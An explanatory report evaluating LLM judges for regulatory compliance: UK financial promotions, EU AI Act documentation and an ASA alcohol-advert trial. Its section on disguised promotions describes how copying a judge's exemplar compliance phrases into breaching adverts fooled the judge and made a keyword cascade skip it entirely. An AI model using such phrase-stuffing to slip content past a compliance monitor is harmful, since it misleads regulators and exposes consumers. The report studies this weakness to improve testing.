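Expert labels are feasible in this field. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test set based on Chinese financial regulations, in which experts labelled both the customer's query and the model's response. It covers conversations with a language model instead of adverts, so its labels cannot be used for Principle-Bench. Sarkar leaves a panel of regulators and a new set of promotions from an unrelated model to later work. The existing promotions, prompts and raw responses are public, so a few compliance lawyers could label the 50 or so ordinary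 Duty promotions without seeing the target verdicts. Their labels would show how many of the judge's apparent errors on the Duty were real.

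## UK financial promotions: the effect of added compliance phrases

The model that wrote Principle-Bench's ordinary promotions was not allowed to copy the example phrases in the LLM judge's prompt, but a real firm could use them. Sarkar therefore added those phrases to promotions to test the judge's adversarial robustness. The judge's accuracy fell from 0.74 on ordinary promotions to 0.27 for the Consumer Duty, and from 0.96 to 0.92 for "fair, clear and not misleading".

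### How the disguised promotions were made

Each altered promotion contains at least three phrases typical of the opposite verdict, copied word for word. For example, a promotion in breach received phrases from the compliant list. Sarkar held that the additions did not change the substance of the offer or, therefore, the correct verdict. The model gpt-oss:120b was asked to write 30 of these promotions but refused two of the requests, leaving 28.

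One of the phrases added under the Duty was "Client can absorb a total loss". Applying Sarkar's method to the Harbour Coin advert might add that sentence, a statement that the fees are proportionate and another that the firm reviews every holding each quarter. The advert would still compare the coin with a bank account and leave out the fall in price.

The judge's prompt listed "Client can absorb a total loss" as compliant wording, and the promotion then used the same words. A firm that had to guess which phrases were listed would find it harder to get a promotion past the judge. But Sarkar also wants exemplars to be public so that firms can contest them, and publishing them would let every firm copy the phrases.

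### How far accuracy fell

Sarkar does not report how many of the 28 promotions belong to each standard, but the scores imply a split of 15 and 13 if the judge returned a usable answer every time. No other split allows a whole number of correct verdicts under each standard to produce scores that round to 0.27 and 0.92.

| | Consumer Duty | "Fair, clear and not misleading" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 4 of 15 | 12 of 13 |
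| Accuracy on disguised promotions | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| 95% interval (Wilson's method, for small samples) | 0.11–0.52 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Deception rate | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy on ordinary promotions | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The two intervals do not overlap, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between the standards less than once in a thousand times. Pooling all 28 promotions would give an accuracy of 0.57, which does not represent accuracy on either standard. Sarkar recommends reporting the deception rate separately for each standard.

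The 47-point fall on the Duty is less certain than the gap between the standards, because the 0.74 figure covers compliant promotions as well as breaches, whereas Sarkar describes the disguised Duty promotions as breaches. On the likelier reading of the judge's F1 score, the judge had already passed about half of the plain breaches, and the phrases lowered its accuracy from about seven correct verdicts in 15 to four. A judge that ignored the phrases would do that badly about one time in twelve. On the other reading, the judge had caught nearly every plain breach, and the phrases lowered its accuracy by more than 70 points. Running the judge on the same 15 promotions without the phrases would show which reading is right.

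### Why the Duty phrases worked better

Sarkar attributes the difference to the kind of phrase used. The compliant exemplars for the Duty are short statements of fact, while those for the other standard are general claims of quality, such as "presents a fair picture". In Sarkar's view, the judge gives too much credit to the statements of fact, while the general claims have little effect on its verdicts.

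That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the standard from that of the kind of phrase, because the two changed together. A judge can check "presents a fair picture" against the rest of the advert. If the next line advertises a return of 11% a year with no mention of risk, the claim is false. But nothing in an advert shows whether a client can absorb a loss. So the judge may resist claims it can check and accept those it can't, regardless of how factual they sound.

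The cut-off may also have contributed. On the Duty, the judge ranked ordinary promotions well but passed too many of them, so many breaches probably scored close to the cut-off or above it. An added phrase would have to raise the score only slightly for those just below the cut-off to pass. On the other standard, the cut-off separated compliant promotions from breaches almost perfectly, so a phrase probably had to raise the score more.

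Swapping the phrases would help to distinguish between these explanations. A tester could add general praise to the Duty promotions and false but checkable statements about fees to the others. If the judge still did badly only on the Duty, the kind of phrase would not be the cause.

### Whether an added phrase changes the correct verdict

The score of 0.27 also depends on the 15 labels, which no outside annotator checked. The assumption that adding "Client can absorb a total loss" changed nothing of substance is disputable, because a customer's ability to bear losses is part of what the Duty protects.

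Under the FCA's *Application of the Consumer Duty to Cryptoasset Firms* (2026), leveraged cryptoasset products are unlikely to suit customers who are unable or unwilling to accept significant losses. The guidance gives an example of good practice in which a firm aims a coin at customers who understand its risks and have the money and tolerance to bear them. The firm might then actively show the coin to only a small share of its users. If an advert is in breach because it pushes a volatile coin at people who could not afford to lose their money, a firm that actually restricts the coin to people who can has largely cured the breach, and a sentence reporting the restriction is relevant evidence. Principle-Bench treats loss capacity as one of the four clusters under the Duty and lists this sentence as compliant wording, so a judge that raises its score on reading it is following the examples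 in its prompt.

The counterargument is that adding the sentence does not restrict anything. The FCA's *Finalised non-handbook guidance on Cryptoasset Financial Promotions* (2023) requires firms to consider a promotion's substance as well as its presentation, and expects them to substantiate its statements and carry out due diligence on its claims. A firm advertising to the public cannot know whether each reader can absorb a total loss. UK firms learn about individual customers later, through steps such as client categorisation and appropriateness assessments, which the FCA's *Assessing firms' compliance with 'back end' cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) lists among the requirements for retail clients. The sentence also reads like a note from an adviser's file, which should make a careful reader suspicious when it appears in an advert.

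Which argument is right depends on what was wrong with the promotion. Harbour Coin's advert is in breach because its comparison with a bank is misleading, and no statement about clients' finances can fix that, so its label is still reliable. The label is much less reliable for a promotion whose only fault was ignoring the customer's capacity for loss, because the added phrase directly addresses that fault. Sarkar's scoring guide has a separate rating for each cluster, so a reviewer could sort the 15 promotions by fault and count the labels in doubt.

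If all 15 labels were "breach", the judge passed 11 promotions that were labelled as breaches. Seven of those 11 labels would have to be wrong for the judge to be as accurate as it was on ordinary promotions.

Even then, the judge would have been unsafe as a screen. When compliance depends on a claim that the judge cannot check, someone should check it before the firm publishes, so the judge should escalate the promotion even if it later proves compliant. The 0.27 is good evidence that a firm can get past this judge by making claims without proof, and weaker evidence that the judge misunderstands the Duty. A better test of understanding would give the judge the same promotion three times, once with proof that the claim is true, once with proof that it is false, and once with no proof.

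### What the second judge can show

To check whether the failure came from using one model as both writer and judge, Sarkar had kimi-k2.6 judge the disguised promotions too. On the Duty, Cohen's kappa between the two judges was 0.16, compared with 0.49 on ordinary promotions. Because the two models reached materially different verdicts on the same texts, Sarkar concludes that the weakness must lie in the model and not in the promotions.

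The conclusion does not follow, because kappa does not show which judge was right. Suppose all 15 labels are "breach", so the main judge flagged four promotions and passed 11. Two invented results for a second judge give nearly the same kappa:

| Second judge flags | Its accuracy | Promotions on which the judges agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 promotions, including all four that the main judge flagged | 0.80 | 7 of 15 | 0.17 |
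| 2 promotions, one of which the main judge flagged | 0.13 | 11 of 15 | 0.19 |

In the first case, the second judge rejects most of the disguised promotions, and in the second it rejects even fewer than the main judge does. The judges agree on 11 promotions in the second case, but kappa is low because two judges that pass nearly everything would agree on most promotions by chance.

Sarkar does not report Kimi-k2.6's own accuracy on these promotions, which would be far more informative. If it was right on 12 of the 15, the texts contain enough information for a language model to reach the intended verdict, and a firm might avoid the problem by changing models. If it was right on only two, either both models are easily misled or the labels are wrong, and human labels would be needed to tell which.

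We would also expect the judges to disagree if the labels were doubtful, because competent readers reach different verdicts on a text that leaves the answer open. A low kappa is therefore compatible with ambiguity in the promotions, which Sarkar uses it to rule out.

On the boundary promotions, the judges' kappa for the Duty was a perfect 1.00. That comparison rests on only eight promotions, and kappas from such small sets are unstable. Sarkar warns against reading it as a test of significance.

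### The embedding models' apparent robustness

Sarkar reports that the embedding models were the most robust methods on the disguised Duty promotions, with a score of 0.67, and attributes this to their inability to interpret the added phrases as evidence.

A simpler explanation is that the methods were still giving nearly every promotion the same verdict, as they had with the ordinary ones. A method that always gives the same verdict scores the share of labels that match it, and a score of 0.67 would mean that 10 of the 15 labels matched.

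If all 15 labels were "breach", a model that always gave the same verdict would score either 0 or 1.00. So either the embedding models' verdicts varied a little, or the set also contained compliant promotions with non-compliant phrases added, which Sarkar's method would allow. In the second case, the LLM judge probably got more than half of the unaltered texts right, and its score fell by more than three promotions.

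It is also unclear whether 0.67 is an accuracy or a deception rate, which is what Sarkar's accompanying chart plots. If it is a deception rate, the embedding models were right on five promotions and the LLM judge on four. Neither reading supports using an embedding model to screen adverts.

Keyword counting got every disguised promotion wrong under "fair, clear and not misleading". Sarkar notes that this follows from the design, because the method counts the kind of phrase that was added. But the more likely reading of its F1 score is that keyword counting had also passed nearly every plain breach under that standard, so its accuracy on breaches was already close to zero before the phrases were added.

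### A cascade that never consulted the judge

A cascade runs a cheap method on every promotion and an expensive one only when the cheap method's result is uncertain. Sarkar's cascade scored each promotion by counting keywords and used the LLM judge's verdict if the score was between 0.4 and 0.6. Otherwise, it used the keyword verdict.

The cascade worked reasonably well on ordinary promotions. Their keyword scores ranged only from 0.39 to 0.66, so it passed 89% of them to the judge. The cascade's accuracy was 0.94 on "fair, clear and not misleading" and 0.67 on the Consumer Duty, compared with 0.96 and 0.74 for the judge alone.

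Under "fair, clear and not misleading", the cascade got none of the 13 disguised promotions right, while the judge alone got 12 right. The added phrases pushed the keyword score out of the uncertain band, so the cascade accepted the wrong keyword verdict every time and never called the judge. A firm can therefore get past this system by manipulating the keyword score alone.

In return, the cascade would save only a little time. Sarkar estimates that it would take about 17.6 seconds per promotion if the two methods ran independently, about 11% less than the 19.7 seconds for the judge alone. In the actual run, over a shared connection, the cascade was slower than the judge, at 25.3 seconds.

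The 89% applies only to ordinary promotions, and it dropped to zero on the disguised ones. A firm buying such a system could easily take the figure to mean that the better judge sees nearly everything. Sarkar calls this a structural hazard for any cascade whose first stage is the direct target of the altered wording. One remedy is to let the cheap method send promotions to a reviewer but never pass them. The judge would then have to read every promotion that the cheap method did not flag, which would remove most of the saving in a market where most adverts comply.

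### Compliance language without the practice

Sarkar calls the judge's failure "compliance theatre", meaning that a firm supplies the right phrases and leaves its practice unchanged. Sarkar attributes the warning to legal scholarship but cites no particular work. Compliance theatre resembles the creative compliance that Black and colleagues describe, but it takes less effort. The firm that bundles its orders to escape a deadline has to change how it handles them, while a firm can add "Client can absorb a total loss" to an advert without changing anything else.

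People accept compliance phrases too. Mortgage Solutions' *FCA highlights insufficient testing and follow ups in accordance with Consumer Duty* (2026) reports the FCA's finding that some firms said they had "considered vulnerability" without showing what changed. The FCA's *Review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise standards* reports that some firms that approve adverts had let through unsubstantiated claims, and some had relied on third-party templates instead of doing proper checks.

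The nearest parallel to the disguised promotions is in GRIP's *Crypto firms need to improve compliance outcomes says FCA*. Before buying cryptoassets under a category such as certified sophisticated investor, a customer has to make a statement that fits that category. The poor practices listed include accepting correctly worded statements without checking whether they were true, for example by not confirming that the customer had named a genuine FCA-authorised firm.

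None of these reviews gives a deception rate for human approvers, so they do not show whether people would have done better than the judge on the same 15 promotions. Human approvers do have the advantage of being able to ask the firm for evidence before deciding, while Sarkar's judge had only the text.

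## EU AI Act documents: agreement with legal experts

In Principle-Bench, each label records Sarkar's instruction to the model that wrote the promotion, and no lawyer checked it. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) also uses texts written by a model, but people with legal training labelled them. The texts are 120 excerpts from technical documentation for invented AI systems, and the standards come from the EU AI Act. In the version revised in February 2026, the best of ten LLM judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on all but 7 excerpts, on a scale of 1 to 5. However, a judge could reach most of that agreement just by noticing whether an excerpt contained a deliberate flaw.

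### Five articles and 120 generated excerpts

The AI Act places heavy requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications or sets credit scores. Before putting such a system on the EU market, the provider (the company that develops it) must assess whether it complies. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that an assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500, which gives firms a reason to try a language model. The benchmark covers five articles of the Act, each with at least one evaluative standard.

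| Article | Subject | Evaluative words |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | The remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable" |
| 10 | Data | Data sets are "sufficiently representative" |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Traceability is "appropriate to the intended purpose" |
| 14 | Human oversight | People can "effectively" oversee the system |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system achieves "an appropriate level" of each |

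Providers publish almost no documentation of this kind, so OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini wrote it in three steps. The model first described systems for eight high-risk uses, from traffic safety to credit scoring. For each system and article, it then wrote "compliance profiles", short instructions on whether and how the system should breach the article. Finally, it wrote documentation to fit each profile, in the provider's voice. A third of the profiles were meant to produce text showing compliance, and the rest text showing a breach.

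One of the invented systems, SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, predicts road hazards. In its profile, the training data came mostly from wealthy central districts. In the finished excerpt, the provider reports that outlying areas have about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports. The provider also reports that the system's risk scores were 17% lower on average for incidents in under-sampled areas. It partly corrected the imbalance and put a warning in the operating instructions.

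### How the experts made the labels

Compliance profiles guided the writing of the excerpts, but the labels came from annotators who never saw the profiles. Three of the six annotators independently scored each excerpt from 1, a very low probability that it showed compliance with the article, to 5, a very high probability, and gave a written reason for each score. The six were two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and one law student. They attended a training session on the Act and spent about 20 minutes on each excerpt. Marino and colleagues used the median of the three scores as the reference label.

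Annotators gave SafeRoute scores of 2, 3 and 3, so its label is 3, a "moderate" probability of compliance. The annotator who gave the 2 explained that a 1 would be too low because "Article 10 has few brightline requirements". The same text would have counted as a breach under Sarkar's method.

This is a much better way to make labels for an evaluative standard, because the annotators did not know the intended answer and anyone can check from their published reasons whether two of them disagreed about the facts or about the law. Their expertise is less impressive, since only two of the six named AI regulation as their specialism. Marino and colleagues say they widened the criteria because few people who know the Act were willing and able to do long annotation work. Even specialists would have had little guidance, since no court had interpreted the Act and the technical standards that will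 add detail to it were unfinished. Marino and colleagues describe the benchmark as a snapshot from September 2025.

The median also hides disagreement. If three experts gave an excerpt scores of 1, 5 and 5, its label would be 5. A judge that also gave it a 5 would have no error, although one expert thought compliance very unlikely. Such a split could come from a mistake or from a standard on which people reasonably disagree.

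### Krippendorff's alpha and weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa is a poor fit for a five-point scale because it counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of the disagreement into account. It also works with any number of raters and does not require everyone to rate every item, which suits a design with three raters out of six:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

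A common measure of disagreement between scores is their squared difference. The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same excerpt. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole set, regardless of excerpt. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

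Suppose three experts give four excerpts the scores (5, 5, 5), (5, 5, 5), (2, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 1). Alpha is 0.94. If one expert changes their score for the first excerpt from 5 to 1, alpha drops to 0.51.

Across AIReg-Bench, alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues describe as moderate. The disagreement may come partly from some people scoring more strictly than others and partly from people reading particular excerpts differently, but alpha alone cannot show how much comes from each.

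To compare each model with the medians, the study used a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which follows the same pattern:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference / average squared difference expected by chance)

"Chance" means the same in weighted kappa as in ordinary kappa. Weighted kappa squares the differences between scores, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median exactly on 72 excerpts and missed it by one point on 41. Its average error was 0.458 points, so it must have missed the median by exactly two points on each of the other 7. The average squared difference is 0.575. Assigning the same scores to excerpts at random would give about 4.2, so weighted kappa is 0.863.

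### Strict and lenient judges

Each model received the system description, the text of the article, the excerpt and almost the same instructions as the annotators. Only the annotators could look things up. In the table, the mean difference is the model's score minus the experts' median, so a positive figure means the model was more lenient than the experts. F1 treats scores of 4 and 5 as "compliant", the positive class.

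| Model | Weighted kappa | Mean difference | Scored above the median | Scored below the median | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0.911 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 16.7% | 25.8% | 0.903 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 30.8% | 10.8% | 0.860 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 42.5% | 5.0% | 0.846 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0.845 |
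| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 | 42.5% | 4.2% | 0.830 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 | 22.5% | 35.8% | 0.913 |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 20.8% | 40.8% | 0.903 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 | 39.2% | 20.8% | 0.796 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 54.2% | 1.7% | 0.736 |

The most lenient judge was OpenAI's o3 mini, which scored 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 1.7% lower. A regulator should care more about a judge's leniency than about its kappa, which penalises a score one point too high as much as a score one point too low. GPT-4o has a higher kappa than o3, but o3 would probably miss fewer breaches because it usually errs on the strict side and is better at telling passes from fails, as measured by F1.

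Four of the ten judges are OpenAI models, and an OpenAI model also wrote the excerpts. The four did not all lean the same way, since o3 and GPT-5 were slightly strict while GPT-4o and o3 mini were lenient.

GPT-4o's scores were too lenient overall, but it ranked the excerpts in much the same order as the experts did. Its rank correlation with them was 0.842 (1 would mean an identical order), second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.856. On the Consumer Duty, Sarkar's judge also ranked the promotions well but passed too many of them.

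Marino and colleagues found that a stricter prompt made GPT-4o less lenient on average but also reduced its agreement with the experts. The normal prompt asked for scores that were "rigorous but fair". When they asked for critical, "harsh but fair" scores instead, GPT-4o's mean difference from the experts fell from +0.458 to +0.125, but weighted kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, and rank correlation fell from 0.842 to 0.791. GPT-4o marked down some excerpts more than others, and often not the ones that the experts thought worse, so the order of the excerpts changed. Adjusting the scores afterwards, using labelled excerpts, would correct the leniency without changing the order.

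### Whether a judge does as well as an expert

Gemini's weighted kappa of 0.863 is well above the experts' alpha of 0.651, but this does not show that the model applies the Act better than the lawyers do. Alpha measures the experts' agreement with one another, while kappa measures the model's agreement with their median, which smooths out individual errors.

A judge no better than a single expert can agree with the experts' majority more often than the experts agree with each other. If verdicts were simply pass or fail, and each expert were right 80% of the time with independent errors, two experts would agree on 68% of cases. The majority of three experts would be right about 90% of the time. A judge as accurate as one expert, with errors independent of theirs, would agree with that majority on about 74% of cases, and a judge that was always right would agree with it on about 90%.

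A fair comparison measures the judge and one expert in the same way, against the other experts. Including the expert's own score in the reference would inflate that expert's agreement. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. It sets each annotator aside in turn and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators, counting a tie for both.

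Gemini gave SafeRoute a 3, and the three experts gave it a 2, a 3 and a 3. The test compares Gemini with each expert in turn, by how close their scores are to those of the other two experts. Gemini is closer than the expert who gave a 2, since the other two both gave a 3. It ties with each expert who gave a 3, since its score is the same.

Because a judge costs less than a person, the test allows it to do slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 0.2, or 20 percentage points, when the annotators are experts. For example, if an expert does better on 25% of the items and the judge does better on 10%, the judge can still pass if there are enough items to show that the true gap is below 20 points. The judge passes overall if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

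Marino and colleagues ran this test on 60 excerpts and three annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven passed against none. The expert was closer than Gemini in only 9% of comparisons, so its result hardly depended on the allowance. For o3, the expert was closer in 34%. These results are much better evidence than the kappas are that three of the models could stand in for one of these annotators.

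The test result is still evidence about the annotators' consensus. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test always predicts the annotators' majority verdict, or their average for continuous scores. If all three annotators had misread Article 12, a judge that read it correctly would score worse than they did. The benchmark may therefore be of limited use for newer models, because a model that became more accurate than the annotators would score worse.

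The test also requires the same people to label every item, which may be why it covers only half of the excerpts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws random sets of items with at least three human scores each, replaces one human score per item with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if disagreement very probably rises by no more than 10%. For AIReg-Bench, this means alpha could fall from 0.651 to about 0.616, but no lower. The paper found that around 100 items are often enough, so the full set of 120 should be enough. Across 20 other datasets, models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairs, and in 47% when each model used its best prompting method.

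### Noticing the planted flaw

A model wrote two thirds of the excerpts to contain a breach. A judge might detect the breach without weighing how serious it is, and it might do much worse on real documentation, which has no planted breaches.

The annotators' scores strengthen this objection. About 40 excerpts had profiles that called for compliance. They received about 120 individual scores, or 15 for each of the eight uses if the pipeline spread the excerpts evenly. The annotators gave 111 scores of 5, with 13 to 15 for each use. We would expect these totals if the annotators gave a 5 to nearly every excerpt without a planted flaw and to hardly any of the others. The totals don't prove that the annotators scored this way, but the published data would show whether they did.

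A judge that gave a 5 to every excerpt labelled 5 and a 2 to every other excerpt would not distinguish minor shortfalls from serious ones. Its weighted kappa would still be about 0.80 if the labels are distributed in the same way as the individual scores. Seven of the ten models scored lower than that, and the same seven passed against none of the annotators.

GPT-4o reached a weighted kappa of 0.654 when given only the article number, compared with 0.775 when given the text of the Act. It may have learned the Act during training, or it may have detected a problem in the excerpt without needing the standard that the excerpt failed to meet.

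Marino and colleagues reply that the excerpts are realistic. Their first, shorter prompts had produced obvious and superficial violations, so they rewrote the prompts with help from some of the annotators and asked for subtle violations. The annotators then rated every excerpt for plausibility on a scale of 1 to 5. The median was 4, and 276 of the 360 ratings were 4 or 5.

The plausibility ratings show that most excerpts read like credible technical documentation, but a flaw can be believable and still easy to find. SafeRoute's plausibility scores were 2, 3 and 5. The annotator who gave it a 5 remarked that the data gaps are flagged in the text. The annotator who gave it a 2 was suspicious because the provider had supplied statistics for the bias but none for the attempts to fix it, which "felt intentional."

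The prompts also excluded breaches that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation. The invented providers therefore openly report failings that a real provider selling a product would have good reason to hide. Sarkar's judge failed on the Consumer Duty when a text contained reassuring claims that the judge could not check, and AIReg-Bench excludes such documents by design.

Anyone could partly test this objection without new labels by recalculating weighted kappa on just the 80 or so excerpts with a planted flaw, where a judge has to separate a 1 from a 3 or a 4. If Gemini's agreement with the experts remained high there, the objection would be much weaker.

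### The other three tests, and real documents

AIReg-Bench measures agreement with reference labels, the first of the four tests. Marino and colleagues did not test paraphrase robustness. Their harsh prompt does not count as a paraphrase because it changed the request instead of rewording it. They warn that developers could "game" a judge by manipulating their documentation, but they did not measure a deception rate. To measure one, a tester could start with the SafeRoute excerpt, keep every figure, and add assurances about continuous monitoring and robust governance around them.

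They also did not test calibration, even though the scale runs from "very low" to "very high" probability. The scale defines a 4 as "high probability" without giving a number, so nobody can check whether the excerpts that a judge scored 4 comply as often as they should. The default prompt asked for "well-calibrated" scores, but that instruction does not make the scores calibrated.

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared a compliance tool built on a language model with three licensed attorneys. The attorneys rated violations from 0 to 5 for 324 pairs, each matching one section of a model card (a structured summary of an AI system) with one article of the AI Act or California's consumer privacy law. Their intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement between raters, was 0.594, so they too agreed only moderately.

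The tool's rank correlation with the attorneys' median was 0.626, lower than that of any of the ten models in AIReg-Bench, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. It came within one point of the median on 94% of the pairs, but low-severity pairs raised that figure because they were common and the tool did best on them. It tended to score serious violations too low. Yang and colleagues call this pattern conservative, but for a regulator it means leniency in the cases that matter most.

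Some real documentation is available. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) started from 128 public repositories of AI systems and used the documentation of two, a hiring tool and a segmentation tool. Its experts rated 37 requirements that a language model had drafted for the two systems, but did not decide whether either system complied. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) comes closer to a compliance check. It compares automated checks on two systems in business use with a manual review by lawyers and engineers, covering Articles 8 to 15. Two systems are far too few to estimate an LLM judge's accuracy, but a review of that kind can draw on more than the provider's own account, so it could supply labels for breaches that the provider leaves out.

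## UK alcohol advertising: a regulator's trial on live adverts

Real adverts are much easier to collect than real technical documentation because advertisers have to show them to the public. In early 2025 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising across all UK media, collected nearly 6,000 adverts and had an LLM judge check each one against the rules on alcohol. ASA experts found possible breaches in about 40% of the adverts the judge flagged, and the ASA estimates that the judge caught about 65% of all possible breaches. The ASA had good reasons to find the judge useful, even though a program that flagged nothing would probably have had higher accuracy.

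### How the ASA ran the trial

The alcohol rules are in Section 18 of the CAP Code, which the Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP) write and the ASA enforces. Some are definite. For example, an advert for an alcohol-free beer must state the drink's strength. Others are evaluative standards, such as the rules against implying that alcohol brings social success and against appealing particularly to children.

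The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) describes the trial. The ASA gathered the adverts with Active Ad Monitoring, a system it built to capture online adverts and pick out those that may break the rules. The sample covered one month of paid adverts on social media, search engines and other websites, and included adverts for bars and events as well as drinks.

The judge received the text and images of each advert. Its prompt contained the rules, examples from past ASA rulings, and principles that ASA experts apply to similar adverts. The rulings are better guidance than the example phrases in Sarkar's prompt, because the ASA is the body that decides whether an advert breaks the rules.

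The judge flagged adverts it classed as more likely to be in breach and gave a reason for each flag. It could process thousands of adverts in minutes. ASA staff who specialise in alcohol advertising then reviewed every flagged advert, and the ASA also tested a sample of the unflagged ones.

### Estimating what the judge missed

Reviewing only the flagged adverts is enough to measure a judge's precision but not its recall, because the judge also passes some adverts that breach the rules. If nobody checks the passed adverts, a judge that flags two blatant breaches and misses 200 others appears to have made no mistakes.

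Reading every unflagged advert would defeat the purpose of the judge, so the tester uses a random sample to estimate how many problem adverts were missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge flags 390 of 6,000 adverts and experts confirm a problem in 156 of them. The experts then read a random sample of 400 of the 5,610 unflagged adverts and find problems in six, or 1.5%. At that rate, the judge missed about 84 adverts, so its estimated recall is 156 / (156 + 84) = 65%.

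An estimate of this kind is uncertain because it depends on very few adverts. With six problems in 400 unflagged adverts, the 95% interval for the share with a problem is about 0.7% to 3.2%. The judge could therefore have missed between 39 and 181 adverts, which puts its recall between 46% and 80%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but at this rate the experts would read about 67 adverts for every miss they found. The ASA gives both its precision and its recall as approximate.

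The sample of unflagged adverts also affects the estimate of how many advertisers comply. In the invented example, counting only the confirmed flags would suggest that 2.6% of adverts had a problem, when the better estimate is 4%. The ASA gives these figures for drinks above 0.5% alcohol, after human review and statistical analysis:

| ASA's assessment | Share of alcohol adverts |
|---|---|
| Very likely compliant | 96% (±1 point) |
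| Very likely non-compliant | 2% (±1 point) |
| Borderline | 2% (±1 point) |

The announcement, ASA's *Harnessing AI for good*, reports a borderline share of 1%, which is within the margin of error. The ASA wants such studies to inform the debate about whether its advertising restrictions are proportionate. Anyone who cites the 96% in that debate relies on the search for missed adverts as much as on the flags.

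The review may have overstated the judge's accuracy. According to an ASA briefing note, the monitoring system gives experts a weekly list of adverts with an explanation of the potential issue in each. If the reviewers in the trial also saw the judge's reasons, persuasive reasons could have led them to agree with it, raising its measured precision. Reviewers who know that the judge has passed an advert may look at it less closely, so they may find fewer of its misses and overestimate its recall. The annotators in AIReg-Bench never saw the intended verdict. The ASA could get similar protection by mixing flagged and unflagged adverts and hiding the judge's reasons until the experts had decided.

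The 40% also includes "possible" breaches. In the ASA's compliance estimates, about half of the problem adverts were very likely breaches and the rest were borderline. If the confirmed flags split the same way, only about one in five of all flags marked a very likely breach.

### Stating the strength and implying social success

The ASA published five mock-ups based on real adverts from the trial. One is for a beer described as "alcohol free", with no figure for its strength. Rule 18.19 requires a prominent statement of the alcohol by volume (ABV), because some customers want to avoid even 0.5%. The judge flagged the missing figure, and the experts agreed that the advert was potentially non-compliant. "Prominent" is an evaluative word, and people could disagree about whether small print qualifies, but that question doesn't arise when the figure is absent.

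Another mock-up promises "The night of your life" and shows flying underwear and a brightly coloured cartoon animal. The judge flagged it for suggesting social and sexual success and for possibly appealing to under-18s. The experts agreed only that the advert would probably need further investigation. To decide, they would have to work out whether a viewer would think the drink caused the good night or was merely part of it, and no single detail of the advert settles that. The flying underwear is therefore a fringe case in Hart's terms, unlike the missing ABV, which is a plain case.

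According to the ASA, the judge did very well on the more definitive rules, while rules that need contextual or subjective judgement remain hard to automate. The overall precision and recall could hide a large gap between these two kinds of rule. About 48% of the alcohol-free adverts had potential problems, almost all of them a missing or unclear ABV. If the overall figures include those adverts, the many breaches of this easy rule would raise both precision and recall. Recall on implied social success could then be well below 65%. Separate figures for each rule would be more useful to a regulator deciding which rules a judge should check.

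The *Pulse Report* describes the 48% as adverts with potential issues, while the announcement describes them as "flagged for potential breaches". The announcement's wording leaves open the possibility that some of them are false alarms.

The experts agreed with the judge on all five mock-ups, at least enough to want to investigate further. But they found no likely problem in about six in ten of the adverts it flagged. Including a few of those adverts would have shown what the judge gets wrong about the code.

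### Why a judge that flags nothing has a higher accuracy

The following calculation is an illustration, not the ASA's own count. It assumes that 4% of 6,000 adverts are problematic, which adds together the very likely breaches and the borderline cases, and it ignores the separate rate for alcohol-free drinks. A precision of 40% and a recall of 65% then give these figures:

| | Problem advert | Compliant advert | Total |
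|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 156 | 234 | 390 |
| Not flagged | 84 | 5,526 | 5,610 |
| Total | 240 | 5,760 | 6,000 |

The judge is right on 156 + 5,526 = 5,682 adverts, an accuracy of 94.7%. A judge that flags nothing would have a higher accuracy, 96%, because it would be right on all 5,760 compliant adverts.

The reason is simple. Start with the judge that flags nothing and add the flags one at a time. Each correct flag removes an error and each wrong flag adds one, so the change in accuracy is

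(correct flags − wrong flags) / all adverts = (156 − 234) / 6,000 = −1.3 percentage points

A judge is therefore more accurate than one that flags nothing only if more than half of its flags are correct. If precision stays at 40%, catching more breaches lowers accuracy further. A judge that caught all 240 problem adverts at that precision would also flag 360 compliant ones, which would reduce its accuracy to 94%. A firm that chose between judges by accuracy alone would rank a judge that flagged nothing first, the one that missed 84 problem adverts second, and the one that missed none last.

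Cohen's kappa does rank the judge in the table (about 0.47) above the one that flags nothing (0). Precision and recall are more informative still, because they show separately how much of the experts' time goes to false alarms and how many breaches the judge misses.

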